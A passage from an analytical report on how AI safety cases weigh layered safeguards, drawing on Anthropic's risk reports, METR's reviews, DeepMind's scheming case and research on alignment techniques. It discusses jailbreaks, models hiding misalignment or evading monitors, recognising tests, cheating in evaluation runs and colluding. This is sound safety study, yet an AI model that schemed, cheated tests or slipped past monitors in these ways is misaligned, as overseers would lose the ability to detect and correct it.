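The NRC's July 2026 proposal for the older rules would classify events as inside or outside the design basis by how often the initiating event happens. The agency chose this simpler method because using the frequency of whole accident sequences would usually require a full risk assessment, which it did not want to impose. According to the NRC's August slides, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), analysts could assume for some rarer events that all equipment works unless the event itself disables it. If a regulator with decades of failure data hesitates to require sequence frequencies, AI developers will struggle to produce credible ones.

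### A misuse safety case with a risk threshold

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies a risk target to an AI assistant. A hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer's safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, identity checks, account bans, and rewards for reporting jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards).

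The safety case's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm. T could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. Clymer and colleagues do not specify a value for T. The developer would get one by translating the risk levels in its safety framework, such as "high", into numbers.

In the layer arithmetic, each attempt is a single try that the safeguards either stop or miss. But someone whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the safeguards by how long they delay an attacker. A red team, a group hired to break the safeguards, tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The result is E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

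Experts then estimate the number of misuse attempts per year (a), the damage done by a successful one (D), how long people are willing to keep going (the distribution f(t)), and the chance of success after time t (p(t)). The risk is:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, and it has to stay below T.

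The safeguards change the result by delaying success. If a novice makes Q requests per day:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

For example, a novice who needs 120 answers and asks for two a day would finish in 60 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice needs 150 days to reach the same chance of success. The risk then depends on how many people would keep going that long.

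This method handles shared weaknesses better than multiplying miss rates does. The red team attacks nearly the whole stack at once, so its results already include any weakness it finds that defeats several safeguards together. A separate team tests the account bans, and the developer adds the delay they would cause. The model doesn't use the number of safeguards, so two strong safeguards and six weak ones count as equally good if they delay attackers by the same amount.

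The model needs six assumptions. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. A fixed number of attempts start each year, spread evenly. The attempts are independent. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Novices send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. They also aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from sending more. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose cautious values.

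They also consider what happens if every safeguard fails together because someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer anything. Attempts take time, so the harm isn't immediate. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed T, and the developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month. The deployment can therefore survive for a while after all its technical safeguards fail, but its safety then depends on one remaining safeguard, which is the developer noticing the failure and responding.

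The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the three months come from the example's inputs. The approach would not work for harm that someone could cause within days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. That seems optimistic, since a published jailbreak that works on everything would probably attract more people. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That argument is fair when a developer wants to compare two sets of safeguards, but it is weaker support for a claim that the risk is below T, because so many of the inputs are expert judgements.

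### What testing cannot show

The main objection to the risk-target position is that developers can't test for very low miss rates. If the true rate is q, the chance of running n trials without a miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about e^(−qn). This drops to 5 percent when qn is about 3. So a developer who sees no misses in n trials can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a miss.

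Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made this case about safety-critical software in the early 1990s. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the figures for airliners, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, so testing for that long would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

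AI developers can run automated tests much faster than that, so three million trials may be feasible. But the trials have to be a random sample of what the safeguards will face in use. A million variations on one known trick provide little more evidence than a single trial. Someone also has to judge each result correctly. Finally, the future has to resemble the past, which is unlikely when attackers keep changing their approach.

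Testing each layer separately does not solve the problem. Thirty trials without a miss are enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that a layer's miss rate is no more than about 10 percent. A company could do this for six layers with 180 trials, multiply the results and announce a joint miss rate of one in a million, but that figure would come almost entirely from assuming that the layers fail independently.

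Checking the assumption is no easier. To show that the beta factor is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 attempts that one layer missed, and at least one other layer would have to have caught each of them. If the layer misses 10 percent of attempts, collecting those cases takes three million attempts, as many as testing the whole stack directly. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence with more than modest confidence.

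Even a small doubt can dominate the result. Suppose the company is 95 percent sure that its six layers are independent, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that β is 0.1. Its expected joint miss rate is:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

That is 500 times the target, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the assumption is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that a safety case state separately how safe the system is and how confident the developer is in that estimate. A single figure of one in a million would not show the developer's confidence.

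### Prior evidence, simpler checkers and diversity

Regulators certify airliners without anyone testing them for 115,000 years because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers first study an airliner's design and construction until they are, say, 95 percent confident that it contains no faults. With that confidence, n hours of failure-free testing make another 10n hours without failure likely, whereas the same test alone would give only about an even chance of another n hours.

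The manufacturer also doesn't have to cover the aircraft's whole working life before the first flight. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to start, and experience from the first year then supports flying in the second. Early users face more risk than later ones, though Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the risk is acceptable from the beginning.

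An AI developer can't simply copy this, because the initial confidence comes from understanding how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for most AI. They instead place the confidence in a simple checker, which they call a guard. A guard is ordinary software that engineers can analyse thoroughly, and it steps in when the AI is about to do something unsafe. For example, an AI may fly a drone freely while a conventional navigation system keeps the drone inside a permitted area.

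For an AI coding agent, a comparable guard might be a firewall that blocks connections to outside servers without having to judge what the agent intends. If the AI monitors and other layers let through one dangerous attempt in 100, and the firewall fails on one in 10,000 of those, together they miss one in a million. Showing that the firewall fails that rarely takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or fewer if engineers have good reason to trust the design. The company still has to argue that the firewall works on the attempts that the other layers missed. This is more plausible for a firewall than for another AI monitor, because a cleverly worded prompt has no effect on a blocked connection.

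A guard has to get its information independently too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe self-driving cars in which the safety checker relies on the same picture of the road as the main system. If that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the checker will miss the pedestrian too.

Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious about diversity, which means using several systems that different people have built in different ways. Diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but it is hard to say by how much in a given case. Some situations are hard for every system to interpret, and these don't become rarer as developers deal with more of them. They would therefore use diverse AI systems to reduce how often the guard has to act, and rest the strongest claims on the guard. Nuclear plants are similar, with a control system and a limitation system that keep the reactor away from the point where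 the shutdown system must step in.

The solution works only for harms that a simple program can recognise. A firewall can stop the coding agent from copying access keys to an outside server, but no simple program can reliably tell whether a change to the company's product contains a hidden flaw. To catch such flaws, the company has to rely on AI monitors and human reviewers, and it has no good way to show that their joint miss rate is close to one in a million.

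## The case for judging the whole argument without a fixed number

A company may be unable to show how often its monitors and reviewers will miss the same hidden flaw, but it can still explain why it believes a deployment is safe and let other people judge the explanation. Supporters of the whole-argument position would test a safety case by having someone read all of it, weigh each piece of evidence, and decide whether the conclusion follows.

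Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes roughly this approach. Its reports are a good place to see how well the approach works in practice, because the company publishes its reasoning at length and outsiders have reviewed some of it line by line.

### What Anthropic's policy asks for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in July 2026. It describes four situations that call for stronger protection. A model might help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It might replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. It might have enough access and skill to sabotage an organisation that relies on it, such as an AI company. Or it might automate the work of large teams of researchers.

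In each situation, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. For sabotage, the argument can start simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. Later it will probably need some combination of restricted access and code review, tests showing that the model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. The policy does not specify how many of these could be wrong before the argument fails.

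These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the one on sabotage but doesn't guarantee it will, and it won't commit to following all of them while its competitors do less.

Anthropic's page of updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 description of an older plan with four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks. Each layer is meant to catch what the earlier ones miss. This plan also doesn't specify how many layers may fail.

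Anthropic's policy also notes that laws such as California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. A harm threshold is closer to a risk target than to a failure count, because it sets how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic but does not specify how to design the safeguards. Other developers' frameworks and other laws and standards could still require a failure count, so Anthropic's choice is evidence only about one company's method.

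The policy's main product is a regular risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers the same four situations and rates each in words. It rates the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. For each risk, Anthropic considers how much its own systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, and how large the danger would be if every developer behaved as it does. Because the ratings don't come from a calculation that readers could redo, a reader who disagrees with one has to find the weak step in the argument.

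### Why a developer might refuse to name a number

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case doesn't come from safeguards that can be switched off one at a time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited group of customers. The model can cause harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so Anthropic assesses attempts and success separately. The evidence about attempts includes checks on the training data, tests of the model's behaviour, an internal trial period, and experience with earlier models.

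It is hard to say what it would mean for "experience with earlier models" to fail, since it can only become less relevant. Anthropic gave less weight to earlier models' good behavior because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump over its predecessor than usual. A failure count can't reflect that reduced weight, because it either includes the item or leaves it out.

Anthropic adopted this approach partly because a simpler one had not worked. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The traditional plan was to base such a case on one of three claims: the model isn't capable of doing harm, it is aligned and so doesn't try to, or the controls around it would stop it. Bowman found this inadequate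 for current models, which can already do "quite scary things" when nobody is monitoring them.

In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. The company did not consider these points sufficient on their own, so it also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one. A rule that the case must still hold if any one of its main arguments fails might have blocked the model, even if several partial arguments were convincing together. A supporter of the rule could reply that it should block a model in exactly this situation.

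Threats to AI systems also change faster than threats to reactors. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 by July. One of the revisions rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely. A regulator that had set a required number of safeguards in February would have had to keep checking that those safeguards still addressed the right danger.

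A company can also meet a fixed number without making its system much safer. In the coding-agent example, it could keep adding AI monitors built on the same base model, and an analyst who counts components would report a higher number each time, even if the joint miss rate barely fell. A reviewer who reads the whole argument can ask whether the extra monitors catch anything the others miss, and give the company no credit for them if they don't.

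These are good reasons to distrust a number by itself, but weaker reasons to leave it out, since a reviewer could ask for the count and also ask what it means. Judging without a number depends on reviewers being able to tell which parts of a long argument the conclusion needs.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how hard that can be. It runs to 186 pages and covers an internal model named Model 2, among other systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment, in this report, roughly means that a reasonable and fully informed person would find a model's internal computation unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable.

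The argument begins by dividing misalignment into types. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it would show up across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk covered by the main analysis is the sum of the risks from these three sources:

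covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Each term is a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nobody prevents

The analysis covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model doing poor work on safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. It leaves out other routes and deliberately created misalignment, so the argument needs further claims about those.

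| Claim | What Anthropic asserts | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Supports the evidence for many other claims |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known: size of the harm |
| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Pervasive: probability |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Context-dependent: probability and harm |
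| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Both of those: fraction not prevented |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Pervasive: fraction not prevented |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Routes outside the main eight |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Misalignment outside the main analysis |

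Covert capabilities are, roughly, the abilities a model would need to deliberately get around oversight without leaving evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through all eight claims and accepts several, with reservations. thezvi points out that the formula is an accounting identity, which is true by definition and useful only to someone who can estimate its quantities. Anthropic supports the quantities mostly with verbal ratings, so the multiplication shows how the claims fit together but doesn't produce a figure.

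### Treating claims as components

Cut sets can show which claims the conclusion depends on. Here, the top event is that the argument no longer shows the risk to be low, and a component fails when its claim is false or loses its support. The top event can occur without a catastrophe, because a model could be harmless even if every claim about it were badly supported, just as a bridge can stand after someone finds a mistake in the engineer's calculations.

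In a product, one small factor can keep the result small. The risk from known misalignment therefore stays low if either Claim 2 or Claim 5 holds, and the argument loses that term only if both fail. The same goes for Claims 4 and 5 on context-dependent misalignment and for Claims 3 and 6 on pervasive misalignment. Claims 7 and 8 have no partner. Writing C for the failure of a claim:

argument fails = C₂·C₅ + C₄·C₅ + C₃·C₆ + C₇ + C₈

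Claim 1 is not in this expression because its effect comes through the other claims. Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if Claim 1 were false, as thezvi reports. Claims 3 and 6 would then be the pair most likely to fail together. Claim 3 rests largely on the argument that Anthropic would have noticed pervasive misalignment if it existed. Claim 6 requires the company to limit the damage, which it could do only if it noticed the problem. A model that could hide its misbehaviour would therefore undermine both claims.

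So the argument has at least three single points of failure, Claims 1, 7 and 8, and its failure count is zero.

That result is less serious than it sounds, because every safety case depends on the claim that the analyst has thought of the important dangers, and no second claim can back it up. A reactor's design basis similarly depends on a complete list of initiating faults. If reviewers required a safety case to survive the failure of any one of its claims, they could never approve one. A count of claims is more informative when it includes only those that could have a backup.

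Claim 7 may still deserve more doubt than Anthropic gives it. Anthropic offers its eight routes as a good enough picture of what could go wrong. thezvi objects that a developer who has an answer to each danger on its own list has learned little about how it would handle one that isn't. A better test would use dangers the developer hadn't considered when it designed its safeguards. The objection is fair, and a developer could act on it by having outsiders write some of the threat scenarios and keep them secret until the safeguards are in place.

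As thezvi notes, Claim 8 as written rules out an overall rating better than "low". It puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty.

The expression also doesn't show how unequal the paired claims are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pervasive misalignment has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring and that Anthropic would prevent half of the resulting harm. The remaining risk is 0.0005 of the full harm. If Claim 6 fails and Anthropic prevents nothing, the risk doubles to 0.001. If Claim 3 fails and the chance of misalignment is really one in ten, the risk rises a hundredfold, to 0.05. Claim 3 accounts for nearly all of the risk reduction, so a reviewer could reasonably call it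 a single point of failure too. thezvi rejects Claim 6 altogether, arguing that pervasive misalignment would matter here only because the company had missed it, and that a company is unlikely to prevent harm from something it has missed.

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Claim 1 is false, and that in this case the chance of pervasive misalignment is one in ten and Anthropic would prevent only a tenth of the harm:

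0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.09 ≈ 0.005

That is ten times the original figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. Under these assumptions, a reviewer with a month would do better to spend most of it on Claim 1 than to divide it evenly among the eight claims.

Part of Claim 5 has a similar weakness. Anthropic reasons that a model would have to try something harmful many times in order to succeed, and that monitoring would catch at least one of the attempts. If monitoring catches each attempt with a probability of 10 percent, independently, it will catch at least one of 30 attempts about 96 percent of the time:

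1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If all 30 attempts share a feature that makes the monitor miss them, the monitor has no better chance of catching one than if there had been a single attempt. thezvi also suggests that the early attempts might look like the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. The company would then have its warning but might not recognise it.

Anthropic could back up Claim 1 with safeguards, such as a blocked network connection, that would hold even against a model that was good at hiding things. These would help with only some of the eight routes, since they wouldn't stop a model from doing subtly poor research.

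### METR's reviews

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's earlier arguments in detail. Its reviewers agreed with both conclusions but found serious weaknesses in how Anthropic reached them.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reuses an earlier argument with four main claims. First, models trained by the company's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of their own. Second, an alignment assessment that combined simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internals, monitoring and outside testing found no sign of such goals. Third, the model very likely could not hide such goals from that assessment. Fourth, the model is too weak at concealed reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring and security.

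Anthropic writes that none of the first three claims is sufficient alone to rule out dangerous goals. If two of them fail, the remaining one isn't enough, so this part of the argument can survive the loss of at most one claim. If the conclusion needs all three, the argument can't survive the loss of any.

The claims also depend on each other. An assessment that found nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have fooled it. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed or mostly agreed with the claims about training, the assessment's results and the model's limited abilities, but were "uncertain" whether the model could hide its goals. They thought models can recognise artificial test scenarios, which makes good behaviour in those scenarios less informative. They also pointed to misbehaviour the assessment had missed. In METR's own measurements,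 for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

The review shows how several parts of an argument can depend on one piece of evidence. Anthropic had examined eight routes to sabotage separately, but METR judged the findings on three of them to be weaker because all three relied on the same alignment assessment. These routes were deliberately poor safety research, poisoned training data, and interference with government decisions. If the assessment wasn't sensitive enough, all three findings lose support. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, so that one model's blind spot would be less likely to decide the result.

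The reviewers sorted their objections by severity, and none was severe enough to make them reject the main conclusion. After Anthropic revised the report in response, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, including a complaint that Anthropic hadn't made clear what abilities a model would need for sabotage. It kept its objection about the shared assessment. These corrections are some of the best evidence for judging the whole argument, because a pass or fail on a failure count would not have led to any of them.

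The other review covers the part of the February risk report on automated research. Anthropic's argument there was much simpler. The company argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace one of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey couldn't support that conclusion. The most pessimistic answer available to the central question was that the model had less than a 50 percent chance of becoming a replacement within three months. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.01 percent, so even a unanimous result would not have ruled out a substantial risk.

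Five of the 16 participants had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR also questioned whether the survey supported the conclusion, since research could still speed up dramatically without the model fully replacing researchers, if AI systems did all the experiments and engineering and humans only chose the direction.

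METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. In the review of the sabotage report, METR similarly acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

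This is a serious problem for the position because a company needs its safety case before it releases a model, when none of this experience exists. In both reviews, the conclusion seemed sound partly because the deployment had already gone well. A reviewer who saw only the written argument before release would have had less reason to agree, and for automated research perhaps no adequate reason. By contrast, a reviewer can work out a failure count from the design before anyone uses the system.

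### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that aims to show its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. A team with a background in conventional safety engineering reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). The team included Robin Bloomfield, who worked with John Rushby on the proposal for simple guards around AI systems.

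DeepMind's argument has two steps. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests on related tasks then suggest that the model lacks one or the other. Writing S for the model turning out to have enough stealth, A for it having enough awareness, and T for a mistake in the theory that harm requires both:

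argument fails = S·A + T

If the theory is right, DeepMind can be wrong about either ability and the model still can't do severe harm, so the safety case would survive one failure. But the theory is a single point of failure, and Barrett and colleagues focused on the theory.

Severe harm has happened without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made a change, and the ordinary checks didn't stop it.

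The examples count mainly against one part of DeepMind's reasoning, the claim that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind used that claim to support its theory, and the CrowdStrike failure is a clear exception to it. But both events were accidents, and DeepMind's case is about a scheming model, which might have to make several harmful changes or hide what it had done afterwards. Stealth would then matter more. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the review's own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, if one bad update can do this much damage by accident, DeepMind needs a better reason to think that a model could not do the same on purpose.

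A model's lack of these two abilities may not provide two independent barriers either. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful as a product. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to improve both. One round of training could remove both barriers, and designing the safety case to survive one failure would then offer little protection. The reviewers recommend that the safety case describe what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

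Many of their other concerns were about what the published case left undefined. It doesn't specify how much damage counts as severe harm. It covers "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. It isn't clear whether the assured system is just the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. Without a defined boundary, nobody can say which failures belong to the system, so a failure count isn't meaningful.

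In older industries, engineers normally assess the risks, set targets for reducing them, decide how rigorous the work must be, identify possible faults and estimate how often the remaining ones will occur. A safety case then shows that they did all this properly. DeepMind published no such work with its paper, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company used the case in deciding to deploy the model or wrote it only as research. They also note that DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its company-wide policy, treats misuse, automated research and misalignment as separate categories, so a harm that combines human misuse with a misaligned model could be left out of all three.

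DeepMind made the criticism possible by laying out its argument clearly. Barrett and colleagues praise the case for being unusually open about its structure and about what could defeat it. Six people working about one day a week for three months, with little help from the company, found and tested the claim on which the whole argument depended. They would have struggled much more with a case that only listed reassuring evidence.

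### Who decides that an argument is strong enough

A developer that writes its own safety case has reasons to find it convincing. Anthropic partly concedes this in its policy, writing that asking for strong arguments allows flexibility but that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties, eventually including regulators, decide which arguments are adequate.

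That arrangement is some way off. METR's reviews were pilots, and Anthropic could veto their publication, though the only change METR made to the published text because of this power was to reword one minor point. For the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review but, according to thezvi, did not.

Even independent reviewers would need to know what each risk level means. thezvi doubts that anyone has a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and would lean towards "medium" where Anthropic chose "low". Two careful people can read the same 186 pages, agree on most of the facts and still choose different levels, with no way to tell who is right. thezvi also expects developers to adjust thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, and argues that relaxing a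 rule should require much stronger justification when a release is waiting on the decision.

A safety argument also depends on an accurate description of the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that the August report disclosed. A reviewer judging the safeguards on paper during that time would have been assessing a system that was partly switched off.

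Developers could make this kind of judgement more reliable without accepting a fixed number. For each conclusion, they could list the smallest sets of claims whose failure would leave the conclusion unsupported, and mark the claims that rest on the same test or the same model. The list for Anthropic's August report would start with Claims 1, 7 and 8. A reviewer would then know, before reading the other 185 pages, that the most useful request would be for evidence about misalignment that doesn't depend on the model being bad at hiding misalignment.

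## The case for counting shared causes when the AI may be an adversary

Anthropic's August argument relied heavily on Claim 1, that its models probably lack strong abilities to hide what they do. Engineers who design pumps and valves never need a claim like that. Two pumps may stop together because they share a power supply, but equipment fails without intent. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon is trying to cause harm, and a capable AI model with goals its developer didn't intend might be too. Either could look for the cases that every safeguard misses.

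That is why supporters of the shared-cause position count causes of failure instead of safeguards.

### How an adversary changes the arithmetic

Suppose an AI agent could do serious damage in 1,000 different ways, and each of two safeguards misses 100 of them. If the misses are unrelated, about 10 of the 1,000 ways get past both. An agent that stumbled into harmful actions at random would get through about 1 percent of the time, but an agent that knew which ones to use would get through every time.

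Against an adversary with that knowledge, the joint miss rate matters less than whether any gap exists. If there are K ways to do damage and each of n independent safeguards misses a share p of them, then:

chance of at least one gap = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴷ

| Safeguards, each missing 10 percent | Chance that a random attempt gets through | Chance of a gap among 1,000 ways | Chance of a gap among 1,000,000 ways |
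|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Nearly certain |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

Extra safeguards still help, but how much they help depends on K, which nobody knows for a real agent. K presumably grows with the agent's skill, so a stack of safeguards that had no gap for one model may have one for a more skilled successor.

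The adversary also has to find the gap. Buck Shlegeris points out in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* that outsiders can often attack anonymously and return under another account after being caught. A model working inside a company is more like a disloyal employee, who loses access once caught. If such a model had one try and no idea where the gaps were, its chance of success would be the ordinary joint miss rate. But preparation makes a large difference. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, a monitor that missed fewer than 1 percent of ordinary attacks missed up to 23 percent of better-prepared ones, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*.

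To count causes, an analyst starts from the same cut sets as before, then lists the possible causes of failure and the safeguards that each would defeat. The number is:

failure count by cause = (fewest causes that together defeat every safeguard in some cut set) − 1

The list of causes also includes faults unique to each safeguard, so this count can never be higher than the number of safeguards, but it can be much lower.

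### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this kind of thinking to alignment techniques, which are ways of making a model want to behave well or of building one that is safe by design. They chose seven:

- learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the highly rated ones
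- learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined results
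- representation engineering, in which researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They picked seven that might affect many techniques and used arguments and earlier research to assess all 49 pairs of technique and failure mode. For example, they judge that human feedback is not prone to collusion between AI systems, because no AI system gives the feedback, but that AI feedback is, because the model in training and the model rating it might collude. They also consider debate vulnerable to extreme gains in capability, because a human judge might eventually be able to follow the arguments no better than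 a gorilla could follow a debate between people.

| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Systems generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | 6 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | 4 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | 4 |
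| Narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | 4 |
| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | 4 |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | 3 |
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | 2 |

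Three more pairs are unclear. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification. Its summary table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for the technique, but according to the accompanying text, AI systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, five techniques share the problem of early pretence and four share that of collusion.

The matrix shows how far apart the two ways of counting can be. A developer who combined human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, and assumed that any one of them would be enough, would get a failure count of two. But five of the seven failure modes affect all three techniques, so the count by cause is zero. With all seven techniques, the ordinary count would be six. The count by cause would be one, because dangerous generalisation could defeat six of them and an unwillingness to pay for safety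 could rule out Scientist AI. (That supposes the seven could work together, which Dung and Mai consider an open question.)

These counts are pessimistic because a technique prone to a failure mode won't necessarily fail when the condition occurs. The matrix also treats every mode alike, although some may be far more likely than others.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on today's cheap techniques carries high risk. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, whose costs would put off private companies. They also want research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only failure mode the two clearly share is dangerous generalisation. More generally, they argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard misses 10 percent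 of harmful cases. Adding one that misses 5 percent, all of them cases the first also misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 5 percent. Adding one that misses 20 percent, independently of the first, lowers it to 2 percent.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. It contains no measured failure rates, and it leaves out monitoring, safety tests and rules about how people use a model. In the coding-agent example, nearly everything in the matrix would fall inside safeguard A, the agent's own trained behaviour. The matrix is therefore a good reason to count A as one safeguard however many training methods went into it, but it isn't evidence about whether A would fail together with the rule layer, the monitors or the reviewer. Dung and Mai regard the measures they left out as promising additions because those measures work so differently from the ones they analysed.

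### Failures that an adversary can time

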